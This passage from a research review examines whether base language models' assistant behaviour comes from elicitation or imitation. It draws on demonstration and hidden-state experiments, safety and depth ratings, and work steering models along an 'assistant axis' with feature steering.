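| Demonstrations throughout | 42.5% | 59.8% | 62.0% |
| Tuned version instead | 40.5% | 55.3% | 62.8% |

Base models achieved nearly all of the gain in win rate when they wrote only the first ten tokens of an answer with the demonstrations in context and the rest without them. This supports the elicitation reading, at least for the kind of answer that AlpacaEval rewards, because the model must produce the remaining text from its weights and the question.

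The copied hidden states gave Mistral about 95% of the gain from demonstrations and Llama-2-7B about two thirds. The models had no demonstration to copy from as they wrote, so word-for-word imitation can't explain the improvement. However, the hidden states came from a run that had read the same question along with the demonstrations, so they may have carried information about how to answer it as well as a general signal to act as an assistant. They could also have carried the demonstrations' style, which would still be a form of imitation. Liu and colleagues chose how many layers to copy using the AlpacaEval win rate itself, which slightly inflates the result.

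Separate ratings out of 5 for Llama-2-13B on Lin and colleagues' 1,000-item test show what the opening does and doesn't determine.

| Help given to Llama-2-13B | Depth | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 2.62 | 1.86 |
| Copied hidden states | 3.85 | 3.79 | 2.22 |
| Demonstrations for the first 10 tokens | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4.01 |
| Demonstrations throughout | 4.37 | 4.24 | 4.09 |

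Safety depended almost entirely on the first ten tokens, presumably because a refusal that has begun tends to continue. The copied hidden states made answers fuller and livelier but rarely produced a refusal. Demonstrations still improved depth and engagement later in the answer. Liu and colleagues also found that their method often did badly on requests for lists, where the influence of the demonstrations rose again at the start of each item, much as it does at the start of an answer.

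### An assistant character in base models

If "helpful assistant" is a concept that a base model can select, its hidden states might contain a direction that corresponds to it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one in three tuned models. They had each model answer 240 questions in its normal manner, then in 275 roles, among them a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. The axis is the difference between the average hidden states in the two conditions:

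$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

Steering means adding a multiple of $v$ to a model's hidden states as it writes. Tuned models took on other identities more readily when steered away from the assistant end. For example, when Qwen3-32B was prompted to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

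Two experiments concern base models. In the first, the researchers ran the tuned Gemma 2 27B's answers through its base version and recorded the hidden states. The roles differed along nearly the same main directions in both models, so the base model already distinguished a reviewer from a bard in much the way the tuned one does. But it was processing text the tuned model had written, and distinguishing roles in existing text is easier than generating text in the appropriate role.

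The second experiment tested whether the axis affects what a base model writes. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. They sampled 400 completions at each steering strength, from openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and had another model sort them. Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants, and more who described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Fewer speakers mentioned religious purposes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the tuned models' assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters in pre-training, and that later training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

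This is some concrete evidence for the inference theory, because the base models contained a direction for helpful characters that influenced their output. It doesn't show that they can follow instructions, since the openings contained no requests and the researchers classified only how the speakers described themselves. A model could also imitate a helpful consultant without doing what a user asks. The experiment used no demonstrations, so it didn't test whether a prompt like URIAL works by moving a base model along this axis. To find out, researchers could measure the base model's position on the axis with and without the prompt, then hold the model at its position without the prompt and check whether adding the prompt still improves both its IFEval scores and its ratings.

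A model can act as the assistant without doing the task it was given. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into many separate features, to find those that call up the Assistant during role-play or a story. When the researchers strengthened these features, the model dropped its character and explained how it would play the role or write the story instead of doing so. The effect appeared only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message, which suggests to them that the model calls up the Assistant while processing the user's request.
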